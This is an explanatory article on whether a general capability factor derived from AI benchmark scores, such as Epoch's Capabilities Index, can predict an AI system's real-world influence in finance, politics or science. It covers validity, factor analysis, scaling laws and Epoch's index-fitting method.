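# Can a General Capability Factor in AI Benchmarks Stand In for Influence in Finance, Politics or Science?

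## What would it mean for a general score to stand in for influence?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, mainly large language models, the text-trained systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability or property its designers want to measure. In GSM8K, an early and widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's answer and the correct one.

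Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. The general capability factor is the single dimension along which these scores rise and fall together. A capability index is a published number that summarises many benchmarks and approximates this factor.

Two indices come up often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to an IQ test. Epoch fits one statistical model to all the scores it has collected, infers each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis relies instead on editorial choice for its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1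 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use case, but considers it the most useful synthesis in existence.

### Why people want one number

Buyers are the most obvious audience for a general score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, notes that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. A buyer rarely has the staff to test a dozen models on its own work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

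Forecasters can't follow a trend across many years with a single benchmark, because it stops separating the best models once they score close to 100%. An index can cover a longer period because new benchmarks are added as old ones reach that point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives tracking capabilities over longer periods as one reason for the index.

Finally, regulators need a threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act labels general-purpose models "systemic risk" if they have high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with "indicators and benchmarks" among other tools. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training computation exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a more direct test. They would run each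 model on a basket of benchmarks, combine the results into a weighted sum that captures as much of the variance between models as possible (a principal component), and compare that sum with the score of a reference model, GPT-4o in their worked example. They wrote as external experts to the European Commission, and the proposal is not the Commission's position. They propose the method only for identifying high capabilities and do not assess whether it is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

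### Two kinds of validity

These people care about the score only as evidence of something else. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence of what it is meant to measure. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, which makes its score poor evidence of reasoning.

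Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a result outside the test, as a university entrance exam may predict later grades. Predictive validity and construct validity can each occur without the other. A model's release date predicts a good deal about the model, since newer models are usually better, but it doesn't measure ability. A flawless test of financial knowledge might not predict investment returns at all if market prices already reflect everything that knowledge would reveal.

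Zhu runs what he calls a predictive test on benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. The test predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. This is a legitimate way to study how benchmarks relate to each other, but it doesn't measure external economic impact, which Zhu places outside the scope of the study. To support a claim about influence, a test would have to predict an outcome in the domain itself.

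### Domain influence

Domain influence is the change that an AI system causes in a stated domain outcome, for a stated population, compared with what would have happened without the system. In symbols, for a population of *N* people or institutions,

influence = (1/*N*) × Σ [*Y*ᵢ(with the system) − *Y*ᵢ(without it)],

where *Y*ᵢ is the outcome for member *i*. Nobody can observe both terms for the same member at the same time, so researchers have to estimate the missing one, ideally by giving the system to some members at random and withholding it from the rest. A claim that leaves out the population, the domain, the outcome or the comparison is not yet precise enough to test.

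In finance, the population might be the customers of one retail broker, and the outcome their return over a year, adjusted for the risk they took. The comparison is the same customers in the same year without the AI adviser. The choice of population can greatly affect the result. If the adviser helps its users win trades against other investors, its influence on users' returns is positive, while its influence on the returns of all investors together may be close to zero.

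For politics, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a widely used model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever users ask about it, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. The population could be a country's eligible voters, the outcome could be the share who support such regulation on a given date, and the comparison could be the same electorate without that model. A model that pushes half its users towards regulation and half away from it may change many minds without changing that share, so a researcher interested in polarisation would also have to measure the spread of opinion.

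In science, one could start to measure an AI system's influence by counting the findings from all laboratories working on one disease that other groups independently confirm within five years. Some of those findings would have arrived without the system, perhaps a year later, and for them the influence is the year saved. Papers and candidate molecules would be easier to count, but they are outputs of research, and many lead nowhere.

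An analyst also has to separate a model's influence from that of the people who deploy it. Suppose a political campaign uses a language model to write a million personalised messages. The effect depends partly on the campaign's money, mailing list and choice of audience. If the analyst compares the result with no campaign at all, the model gets credit for all of this. A fairer comparison is with the same campaign, using the same budget and list, but with staff writing the messages.

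Even that comparison is too broad for the question of general scores, because a capability index compares models with each other rather than with no AI. The relevant contrast is between the campaign with a higher-scoring model and the same campaign with a lower-scoring one. A model could have a large influence compared with no AI even if upgrading to a better model added nothing. However, a more capable model may also attract more users or lead people to attempt things they would not otherwise have tried, and a comparison that holds deployment fixed leaves out this part of its influence.

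### The chain from score to influence

An argument from a capability index to domain influence needs three steps. The first goes from the general factor to a domain test, which is a benchmark or controlled task made from the work of one domain. The second goes from the domain test to the effect per use, which is the average change in the outcome that one use of the system produces. The third goes from the effect per use to domain influence. Each step is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

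Comparing many models' scores on general and domain tests can settle whether the general factor predicts domain test results, provided that the tests don't share components. Some do, including two indices from Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Capability Indexes Methodology*, 30% of its Finance & Accounting Index comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, and another 25% from the business questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Both evaluations also count toward the company's general index, so if the two indices rank models alike, the shared evaluations account for part of the agreement.

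Moving from a domain test to effect per use requires studying people doing real work with and without the system. An office may forbid staff to upload documents the model needs, which a test would supply. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot on tasks from US occupations, recording step by step how long the work takes and how much time the chatbot could save. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. Apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles to further savings were privacy constraints and proprietary systems, which a higher benchmark score does not remove. The savings are simulated, and Wan and colleagues state explicitly that potential time savings guarantee neither higher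 productivity nor lost jobs.

A system's influence on a domain depends not only on its effect per use but also on its reach (how many people, decisions or institutions it is used on) and uptake (the share of its outputs that they act on). Wan and colleagues compared their estimates with Anthropic's usage statistics for Claude and found little use of it in 79.4% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Röttger and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which each conversation with a biased model has a trivial effect but millions of conversations add up. They stress that such a model need not be at the technological frontier. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists benchmarks and reach as separate criteria for systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

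Some evaluators make a similar distinction. *Reality Check* (2025) divides the effects of AI into first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, and second-order effects, which are the long-term consequences. It holds that capability evaluations can capture first-order effects. A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to assess real-world impact and outcomes. It leads organisations through four stages to an assessment built around their own objectives.

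It is tempting to think that a chain of fairly strong links must be fairly strong overall. It need not be. Let *a* be the correlation between general scores and a domain test, and *b* the correlation between the domain test and the effect per use. The correlation between general scores and the effect per use can then lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, which most social scientists would consider respectable, the correlation between general scores and the effect could be anywhere from just below zero to one. If general scores are related to the effect only through what the domain test captures, the correlation is 0.49, and general scores account for about a quarter of the variance in the effect. This still leaves out the step from the effect to influence in the world.

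### Ranking, forecasting and replacing

"Stand in for" can mean more or less, and the evidence needed varies accordingly.

The most modest use of a general score is to rank models that are available at the same time. This requires only that, of two models on sale this month, the one with the higher score should have the greater effect in the domain. To support the claim, researchers would randomly assign several contemporaneous models to comparable users in the same setting and check whether the order of the outcomes matches the order of the scores. A strong correlation across all models ever released would not be enough. Zhu points out that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely along an axis that tracks release date, whereas comparing models within one release window holds that trend fixed and is the comparison a buyer needs.

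When used for forecasting, the general score is supposed to indicate how influence will change as models improve. Testing this would require domain outcomes measured in the same way over several generations of models, with forecasts recorded before the results came in. The forecasts would have to beat a simple extrapolation by date; otherwise the score would add no information. They would also need a way to convert points into outcomes. Epoch cautions that its index is linear by construction, but other quantities of interest may not change linearly with it. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Forecasters of domain influence want a similar conversion, but the time horizon is itself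 a test result, and no comparable rate for returns, votes or discoveries follows from it.

Capabilities, user numbers and experience with the tools all tend to grow over the years, so an index may forecast the total influence of AI quite well and still be useless for choosing between two current models. Another index may rank models correctly every year but forecast total influence badly because prices or access rules change.

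The strongest claim is that a general score can replace domain measurement altogether, so that someone who knows the score would learn nothing more from a finance exam, a persuasion trial or a laboratory study. Testing this claim means measuring incremental validity, which is how much better an outcome can be predicted when another measure is added to the general factor. Replacement would be justified only if that improvement were negligible for every outcome of interest, in different populations, and in samples large enough to detect it. The improvement would also have to be negligible for specialised models, which already looks unlikely. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its domain. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the same model can score 160 in mathematics and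 155 overall.

Replacement raises another problem, which affects ranking and forecasting less. Once purchases and legal duties depend on a single number, developers have reason to try to raise or lower it. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so that the index overestimates some models. Hobbhahn and colleagues worry about the opposite and list measures against companies that deliberately underperform to stay below a regulatory threshold. A score that predicted influence well when little depended on it might therefore become a worse predictor once more does, and only continued measurement in the domain would reveal the change.

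## How do many benchmark scores reduce to a few components?

Condensing many benchmark scores into one number loses information, and principal component analysis can measure how much. The method produces weighted sums of scores, like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for regulators. Most of what researchers know about the general capability factor comes from this method and a closely related one, factor analysis.

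### From a table of scores to components

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ilić and Gignac (2023) built such a table for 591 language models and twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Each entry is the percentage of a test's questions that the model answered correctly.

The analyst first standardises every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores would dominate. In this table the standard deviation was about 31 percentage points on a US history test and 11 on an elementary mathematics test. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so without standardisation the history test would contribute about eight times as much variance as the mathematics test.

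Next, the analyst correlates every column with every other and arranges the results in a square matrix *R*, which has ones on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself. Let *w* be a list of weights, one per test, whose squares add up to one. The weighted sum of the standardised scores then has variance *w*ᵀ*Rw*, and the weights that make this variance as large as possible satisfy

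*Rw* = *λw*.

Multiplying these weights by the matrix only scales them by a factor *λ*, so *w* is an eigenvector of the matrix and *λ* is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the weighted sum. Since *p* standardised tests have a total variance of *p*, the component's share of the variance is *λ*/*p*. Each later component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones. A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

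Suppose that *p* tests all correlate with each other at the same value *r*. No test then deserves more weight than another, and the first component is a simple average. Each row of *R* contains a single 1 and *p* − 1 copies of *r*, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*p* − 1)*r* and the component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*.

The mean correlation among the twelve tests was 0.73. If every pair correlated at exactly that value, the first eigenvalue would be 9.03, and the first component would account for 9.03/12, or about 75%, of the variance. Each of the other eleven components would have an eigenvalue of 0.27 and account for about 2%. The actual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. When correlations vary, calculating from their mean gives a lower limit for the first component's share.

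A component that explains 75% of the variance still leaves room for models to differ on individual tests. In the example, each test has a loading of √0.75, or 0.87. Because a quarter of the variance remains unexplained, predicting a model's result on one test from the component would typically miss by about half a standard deviation, which is enough to reorder models with similar general scores.

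The calculation works for any set of positively correlated columns, whatever makes them correlate. A table of household spending would also have a large first component, because rich households spend more on almost everything.

### Factor analysis and the choice of how many factors to keep

Some of the variation in a test belongs to that test alone, for example because its answer key contains mistakes that happen to favour some models. Principal component analysis mixes this variation with the rest. Factor analysis keeps it apart and explains only the variance that tests share. With a single factor *F*, the standardised score on test *j* is

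*z*ⱼ = *ℓ*ⱼ*F* + *u*ⱼ,

where *ℓ*ⱼ is the loading and *u*ⱼ is the part that test *j* shares with no other test. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings. In the example with twelve tests, *ℓ*² must be 0.73, so the factor explains 73% of the variance, slightly less than the component's 75%. The gap is much larger with few tests and weak correlations. With three tests that correlate at 0.3, the first component holds 53% of the variance and the factor only 30%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable. In principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis, the analyst replaces the ones on the diagonal of *R* with estimates of each test's shared variance and then computes eigenvectors as before.

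The analyst needs a rule for how many components to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, the analyst keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning they account for more variance than a single test does. Another rule is to add components until together they account for a set share of the variance, such as 85%.

Parallel analysis accounts better for chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one. The columns of these tables have no true relationship, but some of their eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance, especially when there are few rows. The analyst keeps the first real factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue of the random tables, then compares the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first real eigenvalue that isn't larger. Ilić and Gignac cite evidence that this procedure still gives the wrong number of factors in about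 a quarter of cases.

### One factor, three or eight?

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They regard this as a limitation of current evaluation, since many of the benchmarks measure the same thing.

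Epoch AI found similar agreement using rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a ranking in one category is a good guide to a ranking in another. However, some pairs have only five models in common, and Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly.

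Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the benchmark scores of 591 AI models, but that factor alone did not explain the correlations between tests well. For the journal version of their paper, they started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face repository in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates. They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. That statistical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model had a fit index of 0.81, below the 0.95 they required. A satisfactory fit required a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and three additional links between pairs of similar tests. In this version, the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance.

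Ilić and Gignac's choice of tests probably raised that figure. Nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, and the three composites meant to measure domain knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the factor, but still consider it stronger than the general factor in humans, because human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and verbal tests alone at 0.55 to 0.60.

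In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and included versions of GPT-3 and contemporaries from Anthropic, Cohere and others. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which trades off fit against simplicity. The factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. With almost as many tasks as models, the fit was poor (0.61 on an index that should reach 0.95), but a second analysis with a Bayesian method, which copes better with small samples, gave much the same three groups. The labels are also debatable. Kearns notes that the comprehension factor includes tasks that Burnell and colleagues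 had annotated as domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning and deductive reasoning.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) is at the high end, reporting eight skills found with principal axis factoring. They include long-document comprehension, instruction following, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 helped to name the skills by summarising the tasks with the greatest influence on each. One skill, "precision and fidelity", covers exact agreement with reference answers, numbers or facts. This factor may partly reflect how strictly a task is marked, and it would matter little to a user who can accept a differently worded answer.

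### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the data. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are correlated. Comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The mean correlation among the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. These data therefore also had a large general dimension. Burnell and colleagues then rotated the factors, turning the axes until each lined up with a cluster of tasks, which divided the general dimension among the three factors.

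Rotating the factors changes their loadings but not how well they fit the scores. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in its own model of latent skills, replacing the skills with suitable mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match gives exactly the same predictions. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether models have one general ability plus two narrower ones or three correlated abilities.

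The choice of tests matters more. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they included four tasks that measure a model's grasp of raw text, mostly by how well it predicts the next word. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests include no such tasks, so the factor could not have appeared in their results.

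Haznitrama and colleagues found another candidate for a second factor when they gave models visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which one completes a pattern. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but a high one (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. These correlations are very uncertain because they come from at most ten models, and only six for the comparison with ARC-AGI-2. If they are roughly right, a benchmark collection with enough such puzzles would yield a second factor.

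The number of factors also depends on which models are in the table. The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative evaluation method, points out that factor analysis can only detect abilities in which models differ. An ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or nearly all lack, produces no factor. Psychologists can compare results across decades because human populations are stable enough, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

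The spread of general capability within the sample also has a large effect on the first component's share. In the example of twelve tests that correlate at 0.73, suppose a buyer considers only models of similar capability, among which the general factor's standard deviation is half as large. If the test-specific variation stays the same, the shared variance falls to a quarter of its former size. The correlation between tests then drops from 0.73 to 0.40, and the first component's share from 75% to 45%, although neither the tests nor the nature of the models has changed. A general factor found in a sample that runs from tiny open models to the frontier is therefore little evidence of how well one number separates the five best models on the market.

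Analysts with the same data can find different numbers of factors if they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Imagine six mathematics tests and six language tests that correlate at 0.79 within each group and 0.68 between the groups, like Epoch's medians. The first eigenvalue is again 9.03, the second is 0.87, and the remaining ten are 0.21 each. The second component is the contrast between mathematics and language, a real difference built into the example. Kaiser's rule discards it because 0.87 is below 1, and parallel analysis in its usual form would do the same. An analyst who wants to explain 85% of the variance needs four components, two of which have nothing to do with the difference between the groups. *From Benchmarks to Skills* combined Kaiser's rule with an 85% threshold, while Haznitrama and colleagues relied on parallel analysis, so the choice of rules may explain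 some of the gap between eight factors and one.

The number of factors measures how many ways the models in a sample differ, not how many abilities they have. A few factors can therefore describe models whose abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent in some tasks and poor in similar ones. The ADeLe Team, however, consider it inconsistent to hold that models are jagged and also that they have only one to three underlying capabilities. If all models write fluent prose and none can run a laboratory for a year, their profiles are very jagged, but a single factor may still describe all the differences between them. This limits what a general factor can show about influence, because an outcome in finance, politics or science may depend on an ability that no current model has or that they all share.

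As an alternative, the team defines 18 capabilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Written scales specify how much of each a task demands, and a model's profile shows how often it succeeds at each level of demand. The team used the profiles of 15 models to predict their success on tasks unlike those used to build the profiles, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, but someone still has to choose the 18 capabilities.

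### From training compute to complex tasks

Components are useful for prediction even if nobody knows exactly what they are. The best-known demonstration is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Researchers normally establish one by training a series of models, which is expensive, and the result holds only for models built in the same way. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that others had already released.

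One study reduced standard benchmark scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) to a few components. The models came from 21 families, including Llama, Qwen, Phi and StarCoder, and the benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third emphasises mainly programming.

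They then related the components to training compute. For a model *m* in family *f*, with components *S*ₘ and training compute *C*ₘ,

*S*ₘ ≈ *θ*_f log *C*ₘ + *ν*_f.

Within a model family, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to a component. That amount and the starting point differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. Within families, a straight line fitted against the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

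Finally, they predicted the score *Y*ₘ on a more complex task from the components, using

log(*Y*ₘ / (1 − *Y*ₘ)) ≈ *β*·*S*ₘ + *α*,

which describes an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The weights *β* and the constant *α* depend on the task but not on the family, so models from different developers can inform the same curve. Within one family, substituting the second relation into the third gives back an ordinary scaling law from compute to task performance.

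To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. By default, they fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested them on 30 larger models. They looked at four tasks, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, on which earlier researchers had seen performance jump suddenly at a certain scale. With many more models plotted, the jumps became smooth curves, and the components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training compute did. The components also predicted how much models would gain on mathematics problems from writing out their reasoning before answering.

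The result closest to real work concerns agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Curves fitted to the remaining models, which scored more than 10% lower, predicted the held-out models' performance accurately. However, the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions also used three components and gave particular weight to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a few standard scores can predict agent performance than that the first component can do it alone.

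Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. They report that the curves extrapolated accurately. Because they recorded their predictions in advance, this result is much more credible than a good fit alone. But the study is now dated, because it covers models from 2023 and early-to-mid 2024, before developers began selling models trained to reason at length. Agents at that time were far below human level on difficult real-world tasks. The general approach may well carry over to current models, but the components and weights need to be fitted again.

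Maia Polo and colleagues addressed a related problem that matters to developers: predicting how a large model will perform before anyone trains it. In *Sloth*, short for "skills scaling laws", each latent skill depends on the number of parameters *s* and the number of training tokens *t* (a token is a word or piece of a word). For skill *k* in family *i*,

skill = *α*ᵢₖ + *β*ₖ₁ log *s* + *β*ₖ₂ log *t* + *β*ₖ₃ log *s* log *t*.

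All families share the same three slopes and differ only in the starting level *α*ᵢₖ, which reflects everything particular to a developer's methods, such as the quality of the data and post-training. A new family can therefore be estimated from one or a few small models, whereas Ruan and colleagues need benchmark scores for the same model whose other results they want to predict. On twelve benchmarks, *Sloth*'s errors were similar to or lower than those of a less structured variant that also used size and tokens. Because *Sloth* separates size from data, it can also represent two models that used the same compute differently and ended up with different skills.

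### How Epoch AI fits its index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and no such table exists for models from different years. Nobody runs GPT-2 on research-level mathematics, or the newest model on a test that earlier models already solved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method handles the missing scores by estimating the difficulty of benchmarks along with the capability of models. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table.

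For model *m* and benchmark *b*, the expected score is

score = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *C*ₘ is the model's capability (here *C* no longer stands for compute) and *D*_b the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope *α*_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions and high for one whose questions are all about equally hard.

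A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predict scores closest to the observed ones. Many solutions fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if one shifts all capabilities and difficulties by the same amount, or stretches the scale and reduces the slopes to compensate. Ho and colleagues select one solution by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses the same method with a different scale.

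On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%, but on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would be 23% and 88%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce different gaps in percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The method can also place two models that never took the same test on a common scale, if other models' scores link the tests they took.

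The fit is good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the predictions account for 81% of the variance on average, though those scores had already been used in the fit. Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding test with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variance in the rest. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore usually predicted time horizons better than using a single one.

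The model assumes that capability has a single dimension, so none of this shows that it does. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. The scale is also least reliable at the frontier, where people most want to use it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them yet and the flat lower end of the curve provides little information. The ADeLe Team add that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so a model's value can change without any change to the model.

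Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. In a separate component analysis, Epoch AI also found a second dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness".

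## Is the factor one ability, or a product of time, scale and developers' choices?

The nickname comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which also offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can write, code and do mathematics, so developers work on all of these abilities.

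AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Some years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of largely unselected web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

In the factor equation *z*ⱼ = *ℓ*ⱼ*F* + *u*ⱼ, *F* is the ability under the deep explanation and the developer's overall spending on the model under the contingent explanation. If developers who spend more on coding also spend more on mathematics, the two scores can correlate as strongly as if one ability produced both, so the correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right.

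Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence for over a century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson instead proposed that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small abilities, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If these abilities are independent and equally important, and each test draws on a random 73% of them, two tests will correlate at about 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among their twelve benchmarks. Only about 2% of the abilities would be used in all twelve tests.

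The difference hardly matters for a domain that developers keep training for, but it matters a great deal for one that nobody trains for, such as the insolvency law of a small country. Suppose next year's model scores ten points higher on a capability index. It will also be better at insolvency law in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. If Thomson is right, the gain in insolvency law depends on how many of the small abilities that improved are also useful there.

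Existing score tables are weak evidence on this question because they mostly contain tasks that developers have reason to work on. Epoch AI, for example, aims to collect benchmarks for its index that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers would want to do well on valuable and widely used benchmarks even without the index.

### The component that picks out Claude models

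For its component analysis, Epoch AI used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results for several reasoning settings, Epoch kept the best. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight.

The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

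In a parallel analysis, the second component was on the borderline of what could be due to chance. It had high positive weights on agentic tasks, such as simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio. Two visual benchmarks and the hardest FrontierMath tier had negative weights. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

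Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that the general factor depends on developers' choices rather than reflecting a single underlying ability.

The filled-in scores are a weak point. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably other Claude models, so one model's strong result on an office benchmark can raise the filled-in scores of others that nobody tested on it. The procedure may also inflate the first component, because it relies on the assumption that models with similar scores on shared tests would score similarly on the rest. The five Claude models also presumably share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than five independent observations would.

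Even a real second component would not rule out a single underlying ability. A model that reads images badly will fail visual tasks however well it reasons. That could explain the results on visual benchmarks, but not those on mathematics benchmarks.

Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern using a method that doesn't rely on neighbouring models. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that it builds separate indices for mathematics and software engineering by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimating every model's capability from the scores in that domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general index in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. They have tended to score below it in mathematics, but that gap may be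 closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general index. The software advantage therefore looks real. New investment in mathematics by Anthropic would explain the change there, but outsiders can't check whether that happened.

Developers' spending may be better evidence against a single ability than the second component is. Epoch AI points out that developers pay heavily for specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability determined performance on every task. However, training on such data might also improve a model at tasks outside those industries.

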